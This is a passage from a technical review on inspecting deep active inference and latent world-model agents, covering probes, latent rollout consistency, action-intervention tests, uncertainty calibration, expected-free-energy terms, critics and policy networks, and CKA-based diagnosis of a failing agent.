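Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) avoid the labelling problem in *StarWM* by using a simpler environment. A coloured shape appears over random video backgrounds, and four actions change its colour, size and type in fixed cycles, so its true properties after any sequence of imagined actions can be worked out from the starting labels. They probed DreamerV3 and found that its ability to predict the shape's type collapsed after 15 imagined steps. A model they designed to ignore the background kept nearly all of this information. It isn't clear whether they retrained the probes on imagined states, so the same mismatch might have affected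 DreamerV3's result.

Their environment also shows that losing information is not always a fault. The shape jumps to a random position at every step, so its current position doesn't help predict later ones. In a variant where the shape moves steadily, their model preserves the shape's position through 15 steps. An inspector should therefore count the loss of a quantity as a fault only if that quantity can be predicted from the starting state and the actions.

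### Latent rollout consistency

A probe needs labels, and it tests only the quantity someone chose. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose a measure that needs neither. They start from a definition of a faithful latent world model. Let $f$ be the true dynamics of the environment, $\hat f$ the learned transition network, and $r$ the function that takes a true state to its latent state, by way of the observations and the encoder. The model is faithful if it meets two conditions:

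$$\hat f(r(s),a) = r(f(s,a)) \;\;\text{for all } s, a, \qquad\qquad r(s) = r(s') \;\Rightarrow\; s = s'$$

The equation on the left requires that encoding the current state and then predicting gives the same latent vector as letting the world change and then encoding the result. The condition on the right requires different world states to have different latent states, so that the encoder loses no information.

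Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how nearly a model meets the first condition over $H$ steps. For each recorded episode $e$, the inspector starts the model at the beginning, feeds it the recorded actions but no further observations, and compares the imagined state $\hat z_{e,H}$ with the filtered state $z_{e,H}$ from the recording. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compute an $R^2$ for each latent coordinate and weight it by that coordinate's variance, which simplifies to

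$$\text{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H}\rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar z_H$ is the average filtered state at step $H$. The scale is the same as for a probe's $R^2$. Rotating the latent space doesn't change any of these distances, so the measure works even when nobody knows what the coordinates represent.

LRC can be high even when the transition network loses important information, because it weights information by its variance in latent space. If the presence of an obstacle accounts for 1% of that variance, and the network loses it completely but predicts everything else exactly, LRC is still 0.99. LRC can also be high when the encoder discards most information about the world, since what remains may be easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore use probes alongside LRC to check what the latent state contains.

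In a random environment, even a perfect model would score below 1, because it can't predict which future will occur. The test environments are deterministic, but DreamerV3 makes random predictions, so 500 imagined futures from each starting state are averaged before its score is computed.

### High reward with wrong predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three world models, none of which belongs to an active inference agent. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing observations and predicting rewards. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstructing images. LeWM learns only to predict its own next latent state, and a separate planner then uses the model. The tests cover three simple control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, a version of CartPole in which the pole starts hanging down, and reaching a target with a two-link arm. Each model trained separately on the true state and on images,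 with four random seeds.

The CartPole scores show that reward is a poor measure of prediction quality. In the rows with an image, the encoder received a single frame plus the true velocities, and the transition network then predicted without further observations.

| Model | Input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
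| TD-MPC2 | Image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | Image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward with either input, although its 30-step predictions from images were barely better than the average. LeWM predicted far better from the same images but earned much less. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the reward-trained agents' policy and value networks may compensate for a poor transition model. The same might happen in a deep active inference agent with a policy network or a critic, so good performance isn't evidence that its imagined states are right.

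The paper's abstract is too broad in claiming that no model studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment, since LeWM with the true state as input has a near-perfect LRC on CartPole and a reasonable reward. The claim fits the models trained on images much better.

Images are difficult partly because the probes read velocity less accurately than position. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave TD-MPC2 the true velocities alongside three image frames, its 10-step LRC rose from 29.6% to 80.8%. Adding the velocities didn't improve DreamerV3, perhaps because they reached its filtered states but not its imagined ones.

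Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also built a controlled case to show why probes on filtered states can't replace a test of the dynamics. It uses CartPole with no learned model. The "latent state" is the true state, and a planner tries out action sequences in an exact copy of the simulator. They then add random noise to the copy's predictions. Probes still score an $R^2$ of 1, because the latent state is still the true current state. But the planner chooses actions from wrong predictions, and the reward falls along with LRC.

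A second version hid the true state behind an invertible nonlinear transformation and added the same noise to the predictions. Linear probes did badly even without noise, while nonlinear ones still scored 1. Neither score tracked the damage to the dynamics.

In a third version, the predictions were exact but the encoder was noisy. LRC collapsed here too, because small errors in the starting state grew over the rollout. The probe scores and the reward could still stay high. A low LRC therefore doesn't prove that the transition network is at fault, and an inspector should first check the encoder's belief at the starting state.

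### Testing the effects of actions

A planner needs to know how the futures that different actions produce will differ. The driver needs to compare swerving with going straight, whereas Kwon and colleagues compared roads with obstacles to roads without. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tests the effects of actions directly, again on models outside active inference. The test starts the environment and the model from the same state, applies the same alternative actions to both, and compares the differences between outcomes in the model with those in the environment.

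The test has three stages, and a failure at one makes the later ones uninterpretable.

1. A probe must be able to read the quantity from filtered states.
2. The same probe must be able to detect the real effect of the actions, using filtered states from after the environment has carried them out.
3. Only then does the inspector compare the effect in imagined states with the real one.

Vakalis applied this to three trained copies of LeWM on a simulated running animal, using the speed of its torso after five steps as the quantity. The probe read current speed with an $R^2$ of about 0.6 and real effects with an $R^2$ of 0.13 to 0.20. For imagined effects, $R^2$ was between −6.3 and −3.4, so predicting that the actions made no difference would have been more accurate.

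Most of the latent vector nevertheless moved in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 between the imagined and real changes (1 means an identical direction). But the part related to torso speed pointed almost at right angles to the real effect and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A measure over the whole latent vector could easily miss this error.

The probe detected real effects only weakly, so the exact size of the failure is uncertain. The failure also varied between models, so each transition network needs its own test. In PreJEPA, a model built on a pretrained image encoder, imagined effects on torso speed nearly vanished instead of going in the wrong direction.

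### Whether the agent's uncertainty gives a warning

An agent could use poor predictions safely if it could detect which ones were poor. The driver uses an ensemble of five networks that each predict the next latent state, and it treats the prediction as uncertain where they disagree. Kwon and colleagues checked whether disagreement differed between sequences with and without obstacles. Disagreement detected obstacles with an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15, about the same as guessing.

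Disagreement is meant to detect ignorance, not obstacles, so this result alone doesn't show that it fails to track prediction errors. It does show that the agent had no warning in the cases where the probe's obstacle signal faded. Kwon and colleagues describe the five networks as having the same blind spot. If all five predict that an obstacle will fade at the same rate, their disagreement is zero even though every prediction is wrong.

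Higher disagreement near obstacles might not have helped the driver anyway. EFE rewards expected information gain, and this agent uses disagreement as a stand-in for it, so the planner would have scored trajectories near obstacles slightly better. A designer who wants caution has to use disagreement separately from EFE.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) compared disagreement with actual error in RSSM agents on four simulated control tasks, with five seeds each. They ran the agents' imagined action sequences in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the true ones. The error grew over 50 imagined steps. Disagreement stayed low throughout when the starting states were familiar, but when they were unfamiliar it began high and soon fell to the same low level, even though the predictions were still inaccurate.

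Berger and colleagues suggest that imagined states drift towards parts of the latent space that training covered well. The networks' predictions agree there, so a confident prediction can describe a familiar situation that isn't the one the agent is in. The evidence for this drift comes from two-dimensional plots, and Berger and colleagues describe it as an observation rather than a definitive finding. The agents also overestimated the reward of their imagined futures. An active inference agent with preferences fitted to expert driving might make a similar mistake, because imagined states that drift towards familiar driving would look like preferred ones.

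Disagreement works better in other models. Singh found that its rank correlation with error was 0.90 after 100 steps in the four-legged robot's model, which predicts measured quantities instead of a learned latent state. Vakalis found a correlation of 0.68 in PreJEPA when the actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.03 when they were random. Disagreement may therefore fail to warn of errors when a planner samples unusual actions, even though a warning is needed then.

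Even a signal that ranks errors correctly can understate their size. If a model predicts a value with a Gaussian, the true value should be within one standard deviation of the mean about 68% of the time. After 100 steps, this was true of the robot's ensemble only 4.6% of the time. One cause was that the program fed every member the same averaged prediction at each step, so their differences couldn't build up. When Singh fed each member its own predictions instead, the figure rose to 33%. The members also share most of their network, so their predictions can differ only about what the shared part represents.

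### A procedure for comparing imagined and filtered states

An inspector can apply these methods together to recordings from the agent. The recordings should include episodes not used in training, with the observations, the actions and, if possible, labels for a few quantities that matter to the task.

1. Choose a starting moment, save the filtered state, and run the transition network forward with the recorded actions but no new observations. Continue for at least as many steps as the agent plans ahead.
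2. At every step, compare the imagined state with the filtered state from the same moment in the recording. Compute LRC across many episodes, and include a baseline that assumes nothing changes.
3. Apply one probe, trained on filtered states, to both kinds of state at each step, using the label for that moment. This removes the timing problem in the driving study.
4. Train a new probe on the imagined states for each step, and test it on episodes it hasn't seen.
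5. Where a simulator allows it, repeat the test with different actions from the same starting state and check whether the imagined differences match the real ones.
6. Check whether the agent's stated uncertainty rises with its error, and whether errors are as large as that uncertainty implies.

Tests need to cover later predicted steps as well as the first. In the example where an obstacle coordinate shrinks by 5% per step, suppose each prediction also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A detector that reads this coordinate has an AUC above 0.999 after one step but only 0.72 after 15.

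The two probes in steps 3 and 4 answer different questions, so their results need reading together.

| Original probe on imagined states | Retrained probe on imagined states | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The transition network preserves the quantity in the same form |
| Fails | Succeeds | The information survives, but in a form the original probe can't read |
| Fails | Fails | The network lost the information, the quantity wasn't predictable, or the probe is too simple |

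The case in the middle row can still cause bad plans. The driver's preference, like the original probe, comes from filtered states, but the planner applies it to imagined ones. If imagined states represent an obstacle differently, the preference may score them wrongly even though a new probe could detect the obstacle. Retraining only the probe would show that the imagined states contain the information, but not that the planner can use it.

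A retrained probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. The transition network receives the actions, so if the agent usually braked near obstacles during the recordings, a probe could infer an obstacle from the braking. Using the same actions in sequences with and without obstacles prevents this.

In DreamerV3, Vakalis could read the task quantity reliably from the probabilities that define the stochastic state but not from samples drawn from them. An inspector who probes only a single sample may therefore wrongly conclude that the information is missing. For a Gaussian latent state, the equivalent precaution is to probe the means and variances as well as samples.

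For step 6, the inspector should compare uncertainty and error separately at each horizon. Both usually grow with time, so pooling all the steps can produce a strong correlation even if the uncertainty carries no information beyond the step number. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks in these models, adds that good calibration on average doesn't guarantee good calibration for the plans an agent selects. A planner that picks the best score out of 500 candidates tends to favour plans whose errors improve their scores, so the inspector should also check calibration on the chosen plans separately.

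Step 5 is usually impossible on a physical robot, because nobody can return the world to exactly the same state and try another action. The recordings then test the transition network only on the actions the robot took, not on the many others its planner considered and rejected.

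## Inspecting expected free energy and the choice of action

Even when an agent's imagined states are accurate, its action also depends on how it scores them and uses the scores to choose. In the door robot, an inspector could read the preference cost and information gain that went into every score.

Deep active inference agents choose actions in three main ways, listed here from most to least inspectable. An agent can simulate futures and calculate the terms of expected free energy for each. It can use a critic, which outputs only the total. Or it can use a policy network, which outputs only action probabilities.

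### Scores calculated from imagined futures

Fountas and colleagues' planner calculates three terms for each imagined step. The transition network predicts a latent state, and the decoder turns it into an imagined observation. The first term measures how poorly this observation matches the designer's preferences. The second estimates how much such an observation would narrow the agent's belief about the state. The third is the expected information about the networks' weights. The program estimates it with Monte Carlo dropout, which involves switching off random units, repeating the prediction and measuring how much of the uncertainty comes from differences between the repeats.

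An inspector can log these terms for every action the planner evaluates. They can also set one term to zero, rerun the planner from the same belief and see whether the choice changes. Flattening the door robot's preference table was a similar test, and it made the robot wait.

Removing a term of the expected free energy from a single trained agent isolates that term's effect on the choice of action. Fountas and colleagues ran a coarser version of this test by training separate agents with different terms. All of them collected similar rewards, but the agents with information terms explored more than one that only maximised reward. Because each agent trained separately, the comparison also reflects what each one learned.

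An EFE term may not measure what its name suggests. Champion and colleagues point out that Fountas and colleagues treat the network weights as random variables in the EFE but as fixed numbers in the variational free energy, and that they make two independence assumptions without proving them. The simulated driver's information term hardly responded to obstacles, even though it was easy to print. Some of these estimates use a single random sample, so an inspector should repeat the calculation several times before drawing strong conclusions from the terms behind one choice.

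### A critic that outputs only the total

Millidge's critic avoids simulating futures before every action, but nobody can supply the correct answers for training it, because EFE includes everything that happens later. The training target therefore uses the critic's own prediction for the next step:

$$y(s_t,a_t) = \underbrace{-r_{t+1}}_{\text{preference cost}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s_{t+1})}[\ln q(s_{t+1}) - \ln q(s_{t+1} \mid o_{t+1})]}_{\text{information term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\bar G(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})]}_{\text{critic's later prediction}}$$

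The reward $r$ replaces the log-probability of a preferred observation. $\bar G$ is a copy of the critic that Millidge updates only every fifty epochs, so that the target doesn't change at every training step. Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's output and $y$.

Suppose the first two terms add up to 0.4 and the frozen copy predicts 0.6 for the rest of the episode, so the target is 1.0. If the true value of the rest is 0.9, the critic learns 1.0 where it should learn 1.3, and an inspector can't see the error from its output alone. An inspector can look for such errors by adding up the one-step scores from a given point to the end of each of many recorded episodes, then comparing the average total with the critic's prediction at that point.

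Even an accurate critic's scores don't include the reasons for them. For example, a robot might be able to lift a lid to see what is in a pot, or move a ball towards its goal.

| Action | Preference cost | Information gain | EFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the lid | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Move the ball | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The critic outputs 1.0 for both actions, but lifting the lid is worth considering only because the robot doesn't know what is in the pot. If it knew, the information gain would be 0 and the score for lifting the lid would rise to 2.5, while the score for moving the ball would stay at 1.0. An inspector who can see the terms can predict this change. With only the critic's output, they would have to find a situation where the robot knows the contents and run the critic again.

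### Separate critics for separate terms

One remedy is to train separate critics to predict future preference cost and future information gain. Because the terms of EFE are additive, subtracting the predicted information gain from the predicted preference cost gives the total score, and the inspector can again see why the robot might lift the lid.

However, both critics' predictions have to be based on the same future actions. Suppose that at the next step, one action has a preference cost of 3 and an information gain of 2, for an EFE of 1, and another has a preference cost of 0.5 and no information gain, for an EFE of 0.5. An agent that minimises EFE takes the second action. If each critic's prediction were instead based on the action that is best for its own term, the predicted cost would be 0.5 and the predicted gain 2, giving an EFE of −1.5, which neither action achieves.

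An inspector can also add two separate critics to an agent that has only one. They freeze the agent, record its behaviour and train the new critics on the recordings, using the actions the agent took. If the new critics' combined prediction differs from the original critic's output, at least one of the three is wrong, or the original critic's output is based on different future actions from those the agent took.

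Splitting the score recovers only part of what a simulated future would show. An information gain of 1.5 could come from learning the contents of the pot, the position of the ball or something irrelevant to the task, and it could come at the next step or twenty steps later. The separate critics also take an unlabeled latent vector as input, so their outputs don't show which part of the situation produced a score.

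### A policy network that skips the score

Millidge's agent samples its action from a separate policy network, so the critic's scores don't directly determine the action here either. The agent uses the critic only to train that network. Training moves the network's action probabilities towards values proportional to $\exp(-\gamma G)$, where $G$ is the critic's score and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the agent favours low scores.

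An inspector can calculate the action probabilities implied by the critic's scores and compare them with the policy network's output. If the critic scores two actions equally, the implied probabilities are 0.5 each. If the policy network outputs 0.9 and 0.1, its KL divergence from the implied probabilities is 0.37 nats. The critic's scores then can't explain why the agent takes the first action 90% of the time, so the inspector has to test the policy network itself, for example by shifting the latent state along a probe's direction and recording how the action probabilities change.

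### Comparing habit with plan

Fountas and colleagues use a policy network alongside a planner, so this comparison is part of the agent's normal operation. Their planner is a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the promising branches.

1. The program starts from the current latent state and follows the tree, choosing actions that have low EFE so far or that it has rarely tried.
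2. When it reaches a new state, the transition network predicts what follows from an action there.
3. The program calculates the EFE of the new part of the branch and adds it to the running averages of all the earlier states on that branch.

The search ends when one action has a clear lead or when the program reaches its limit on rounds. The agent then samples an action, with each action's probability equal to its share of the visits. If the search tried four actions 60, 20, 10 and 10 times, their probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. An inspector can save the whole tree and see which futures the planner evaluated and how it scored them.

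The policy network, or habitual network, learns to copy the search. To measure how well it does so, the program calculates the KL divergence from the search's probabilities to the network's:

$$D = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_{\text{habit}}(a)\,\|\,P_{\text{search}}(a)\big)$$

If the network outputs 0.55, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.1 for the four actions above, $D$ is 0.008. If it outputs 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, $D$ is 0.70, because the network assigns a high probability to an action that the search does not. Computing $D$ requires no labels for the latent state. A sudden rise in $D$ late in training is a good reason to examine the saved tree for that moment.

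A low $D$ is weaker evidence, because the habitual network also guides the search. In the form that Champion and colleagues give, the search assigns each action a priority of

$$U(s,a) = -\bar G(s,a) + c\,\frac{Q_{\text{habit}}(a \mid s)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $\bar G$ is the average EFE so far, $N$ is the number of visits and $c$ is a constant. With $c$ at 1, an untried action gets a bonus of 0.7 if the habitual network gives it a probability of 0.7, but only 0.1 if the network gives it 0.1. In states that are new to the search, the program samples actions directly from the habitual network. The plan may therefore agree with the habit because the search hardly tried anything else. To check this, an inspector can replace the network's output with equal probabilities and run the search again.

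The published formulas also need checking against the code. Fountas and colleagues print the priority with a plus sign before $G$, which would favour actions with high EFE. They also write that the precision of the transition network falls as $D$, the disagreement between habit and plan, rises, but their formula makes it rise if its constants are positive. Champion and colleagues print a version in which it falls. A reader relying on the original formula would expect disagreement to make the agent's predictions more confident.

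### A policy network inside the model

Tree search takes a lot of computation when an action's consequences appear only after tens or hundreds of steps. *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* (Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta, 2025) presents an agent designed for such settings and tested in a simulated industrial environment. The agent's transition network takes the current latent state and a representation of the policy network's weights as input. It predicts the latent state at the end of the planning horizon in a single pass, assuming that the policy network stays fixed until then. The program decodes this prediction, calculates its EFE and adjusts the policy network's weights by gradient descent to lower that EFE.

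An inspector can still read the terms of the expected free energy and the predicted outcome. But this score is for the policy network as a whole, so it doesn't compare turning a machine on with leaving it off at a particular moment. The prediction also has no intermediate states, so if the agent predicts a bad outcome 100 steps ahead, the inspector can't tell from it when things start to go wrong.

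This agent's policy network takes the observation directly, not the encoder's latent state, so changing the encoder's output would not change the next action. It could affect behaviour only later, through the next update of the policy network's weights. In the door robot, by contrast, raising the belief that the door was open immediately made the robot less likely to push. An inspector would therefore be wrong to explain this agent's action by the belief it held at the same moment.

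An earlier agent from the same group, which Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues also describe, is easier to read in this respect. It combines a network that estimates long-term preference value with a planner that calculates EFE over a short horizon:

$$P(a) = \gamma\, Q_{\text{long}}(a) + (1-\gamma)\,P_{\text{EFE}}(a)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5, and the long-term network gives an action a probability of 0.8 while the short-term planner gives it 0.3. The agent then chooses the action with probability 0.55, and an inspector can see that most of that probability comes from the long-term estimate. The reasons for that estimate remain hidden in the network, as with any critic.

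### An agent that almost always chose "down"

Champion and colleagues (2023) built a deep active inference agent one network at a time and investigated why it failed. They used a version of the dSprites task in which the agent must move squares to the bottom-left corner of the image and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right. When a shape crosses the bottom edge, the reward depends on how close the shape is to the correct corner. If it hasn't crossed after 50 actions, the trial ends with a reward of −1.

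In one experiment, two agents had the same encoder, decoder, transition network and critic, but one critic learned to predict expected free energy (EFE) and the other learned to predict only reward. After 500,000 training iterations, the reward-maximising agent could solve the task, both when it always took the best-scoring action and when it sometimes acted at random. The EFE-minimising agent failed under every method of choosing actions, and it also failed with three other versions of the information term.

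To find out where the two agents differed, Champion and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers respond to the same inputs. They ran 5,000 examples through both agents and recorded each layer's activations in a matrix with one row per example and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's average, the similarity of two layers $X$ and $Y$ is

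$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other. It is 1 if the layers match up to a rotation and an overall change of scale. The two agents whose latent states were $(x,y)$ and a rotated copy of it would therefore score 1, even though their individual coordinates mean different things. If one layer contained only $x$ and the other contained both $x$ and $y$, with equal variance and no correlation, the score would be 0.71.

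CKA can thus compare unlabelled layers, but it misses some differences. If one agent's variances were all ten times larger than the other's, the score would still be 1. Champion and colleagues also warn that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, but this matters less here because the two agents have the same architecture.

When both agents always took the best-scoring action, most of their layers were very similar. The last layer of the critic differed, as expected, because the two critics predict different quantities. The layers of the encoder and the transition network that output variances also differed. When the agents sometimes acted at random during training, the differences were more widespread, and the early layers of the EFE critic retained much less information from the encoder.

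The variance layer of the transition network gives the agent's uncertainty about the next latent state. Champion and colleagues ran 5,000 pairs of states and actions through this network and plotted the variances by action. In the reward-maximising agent, the variance was small for every action. In the EFE-minimising agent, it was small only for "down". They suspected that this agent nearly always moved down and so had little data on the other actions. A plot of its choices during training confirmed that it selected "down" almost exclusively.

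### How information gain became a penalty

The cause appears to be the way Champion and colleagues estimated EFE:

$$G_{t+1}(a_t) \approx D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,q(s_{t+1})\big) - \psi\, r_{t+1}$$

Here $p$ is the transition network's prediction, $q$ is the encoder's output for the next image and $\psi$ sets the weight of the reward. A lower score is better, so this agent prefers actions after which the encoder's output closely matches the transition network's prediction. An agent with a working information term would instead favour some actions because the next observation would change its belief.

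The sign changes because the formulas average over different states. Proper information gain averages the change in log-probability over states drawn from the belief *after* the observation, which gives a KL divergence from the prediction to the new belief. EFE subtracts this divergence. Champion and colleagues average over states drawn from the prediction *before* the observation, which gives a divergence in the other direction, and their formula adds it. Millidge's information term, as printed above, has the same form, even though he describes it as encouraging curiosity.

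A one-dimensional example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the transition network predicts the next state after an unfamiliar action with a variance of 1, and the observation reduces the variance to 0.1. After a familiar action, the predicted variance is already 0.1 and the observation does not reduce it further. The table gives averages over possible observations, assuming Gaussian beliefs updated by Bayes' rule.

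| Action | Information gain | Effect on standard EFE | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 1.15 | −1.15 | +7.85 |
| Familiar | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Standard EFE favours the unfamiliar action, while the estimate heavily penalises it. An agent that follows the estimate keeps repeating a familiar action, gets better at predicting its outcome and so has even more reason to repeat it. Champion and colleagues suggest that it settles on "down" because always moving down earns an average reward of zero, since each side has the same number of shapes. If the agent always takes any other action, the shape often fails to cross the edge in time, which gives a reward of −1.

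To test the explanation, they trained several agents on reward alone for 200,000 iterations, then added a fraction of the information term. Adding 1% of it sharply reduced the reward. The example suggests why such a small fraction could matter. With ten dimensions like the unfamiliar one, the penalty would be about 78, and 1% of that is comparable in size to the reward of −1 for running out of time.

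This intervention is the strongest evidence that the information term causes the failure, but it also casts doubt on whether a lack of data on some actions starts the collapse, because the reward-trained agents had already used several actions. The divergence between two very confident networks can be large even if their predictions differ only slightly, which could penalise a well-practised action too. An inspector could distinguish these explanations by logging the divergence for each action just before and after the program adds the term.

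In the later version of the paper, subtitled *A Contrarian Information Gatherer*, Champion and colleagues also tested increasing the weight of the reward, $\psi$, so that the information term mattered relatively less. The original critic had trouble predicting the larger values, so they also tried a critic with more layers. The table gives the agents' performance, where 1 is the highest score reported.

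| Reward weight | Reward agent | EFE agent | Reward agent, deeper critic | EFE agent, deeper critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The EFE agent nearly matches the reward agent when it has a deeper critic and enough weight on reward. The paper's abstract is therefore too broad in saying the EFE agent can't solve the task. However, the agent succeeds because the reward far outweighs the information term, so its success doesn't show that the information term helps.

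The later version also uses small probability tables to show that this problem isn't limited to neural networks. The formula for information gain compares the agent's prediction with a posterior that may start from a different prior. Suppose the door robot predicts "open" with probability 0.9, but the formula calculates the posterior from a prior of 0.1, and the light sensor is broken and reveals nothing. The correct information gain is zero, but the formula gives −1.76 nats, as though reading the sensor had destroyed information. Champion and colleagues write that other definitions of EFE are likely to behave better. Fountas and colleagues' planner calculates the information terms from entropies, and their agent did solve a dSprites task.

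The action-selection formula in the first version picks the action with the *highest* predicted EFE. The later version corrects this, but its formula for the critic's training target still uses the highest-scoring next action. Taken literally, both formulas favour bad actions. They are probably misprints, since the reward-maximising agent has the same formulas and learned the task. But a similar error in the code could also make an agent behave strangely, so an inspector should rule it out before blaming the definition of EFE.

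### What the known roles of the layers contributed

When CKA showed that a layer differed between two agents, Champion and colleagues already knew from the design that this layer gave the transition network's uncertainty. They also knew that the network took the action as an input, so they could plot uncertainty by action. Knowing these roles helped them form a hypothesis quickly, without interpreting any latent dimensions. In an ordinary network that maps images to actions, they would first have had to find out what the layer did.

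But the roles didn't establish the cause, because the high variance for other actions may well have resulted from always choosing "down". Champion and colleagues needed the formula for the score to explain the choice, and they had to change the training objective to test that explanation. In the later version, they identify the fixation on "down" by plotting the agent's actions, which requires no access to its networks. An inspector should make that plot first because it takes almost no effort.

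The name of the information term may even have delayed the diagnosis, because someone who knows that EFE includes a reward for curiosity would look almost anywhere else for the cause of a repetitive agent. A term's role depends on the formula that the code computes, and this formula penalised what the term's name suggests it should reward.

Layer comparisons can also look reassuring when an agent fails. Champion and colleagues added a policy network to their agent and trained fifteen versions of it. All but one crashed because of numerical errors, and the remaining one performed no better than random. Yet its policy network and critic had learned similar representations, as measured by CKA, which Champion and colleagues take as a sign that the policy network was learning correctly. They suspect that the problem was how the agent sampled its actions. If a critic gives two actions scores of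 0.50 and 0.52, the implied probabilities are 0.505 and 0.495 unless the program magnifies the difference. Two networks can therefore have similar representations and agree closely on the action probabilities while the agent acts almost at random.

### When the model remembers and the policy forgets

The reward-maximising agent without a policy network solved the task, but it predicted the movement of shapes less well than an agent that had only taken random actions. Champion and colleagues suggest this is because good behaviour produced less varied training data. Conversely, an agent can keep a good model but stop behaving well.

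*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) trained agents of the DreamerV3 family on one task after another. Their performance on the old tasks collapsed, even though they continued to train on all their earlier experience. But probes showed that the world model could distinguish rewards in the old tasks about as well as before. Value estimates and predictions of when an episode would end also survived, and only the behaviour of the actor, the agents' policy network, had collapsed.

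The study then froze the world model and tried to restore a lost skill using only imagined episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed with all three random seeds, but a second method, which scored the imagined episodes and trained the actor to imitate the agent's own behaviour in them, succeeded with all three. The world model therefore still contained enough information to perform the task, and the actor had stopped using it. Mixing this method into normal training allowed agents to retain sequences of four tasks with all three seeds, which replaying old experience alone never achieved.

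The study used only three seeds, its probes covered only the quantities it measured, and its agents maximise reward rather than EFE. But an active inference agent that samples its actions from a policy network has the same division between model and behaviour. An inspector might read an accurate belief from its encoder, an accurate prediction from its transition network and a sensible score from its critic, and still be unable to explain why it drives into a wall. Agents that score candidate actions before each choice are less prone to this problem, since they still use the model to decide.

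An inspector can test whether the policy network is at fault by replacing it with a planner that scores imagined futures, while keeping the agent's other networks. If the agent then performs the old task, its model was good enough and the policy network had lost the skill.

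## Whether the networks need ordinary mechanistic interpretability

Replacing a policy network with a planner can show that the network is at fault, but not what went wrong inside it. The tests of the encoder and the transition network have the same limit, because they compare a network's output with a better answer, or look for named quantities in a latent state, without examining the computation between input and output.

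How much an inspector needs mechanistic interpretability depends on the inputs the network can receive. A small network trained to output the door robot's posterior has only two possible inputs, light and dark. Once an inspector has recorded its two outputs, 0.63 and 0.10, they can predict everything it will do without knowing how its weights produce those numbers.

A transition network can receive far more inputs than anyone can record. Suppose that in every recording, a simulated driver brakes when an obstacle is ahead and accelerates when the road is clear. Two transition networks could then predict the recordings equally well for different reasons.

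| Current state | Action | Prediction if the network relies on the state | Prediction if it relies on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Brake | Obstacle | Obstacle |
| Clear | Accelerate | Clear | Clear |
| Obstacle | Accelerate | Obstacle | Clear |
| Clear | Brake | Clear | Obstacle |

The recordings contain only the cases in the first two rows, so both networks pass every comparison between imagined and filtered states. But a planner also evaluates accelerating towards an obstacle. The network that relies on the action predicts that the obstacle will disappear, which makes accelerating look like a good plan.

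An inspector who suspects this fault can feed the network an obstacle state with the accelerate action and read the prediction, without looking inside. Internal analysis is mainly useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to test for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. They therefore consider internal analysis necessary for guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs.

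### The case for looking inside

These networks are trained by gradient descent, like other neural networks, and nothing in the loss favors a computation that people can read. For example, a transition network that takes ten latent numbers and one of four actions, passes them through two hidden layers of 512 units each, and outputs ten means and ten variances has about 280,000 weights. The active inference equations specify the roles of its inputs and outputs, but not of its 1,024 hidden units.

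This argument is correct, but it shows only that the hidden units are unlabeled. An inspector may not need to know what they do. Champion and colleagues explained their agent's fixation on "down" without interpreting any hidden units.

A stronger argument applies to agents with an RSSM, because information can sit outside the variable that is meant to hold the belief. Benfeghoul and colleagues explain that in DreamerV3, the memory vector and the stochastic state together feed the networks that predict rewards, the end of the episode and the image. The KL term compares two distributions over the stochastic state only. No term in the free energy directly limits what the memory vector contains or makes it represent uncertainty.

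Suppose a robot sees someone put a ball in a pot and put the lid on. Its memory vector could encode that the ball is in the pot while the Gaussian over its stochastic state contains no information about the ball. An inspector who examined only the Gaussian would conclude that the robot had forgotten the ball. Refining the Gaussian wouldn't help, because the memory vector stays fixed during refinement.

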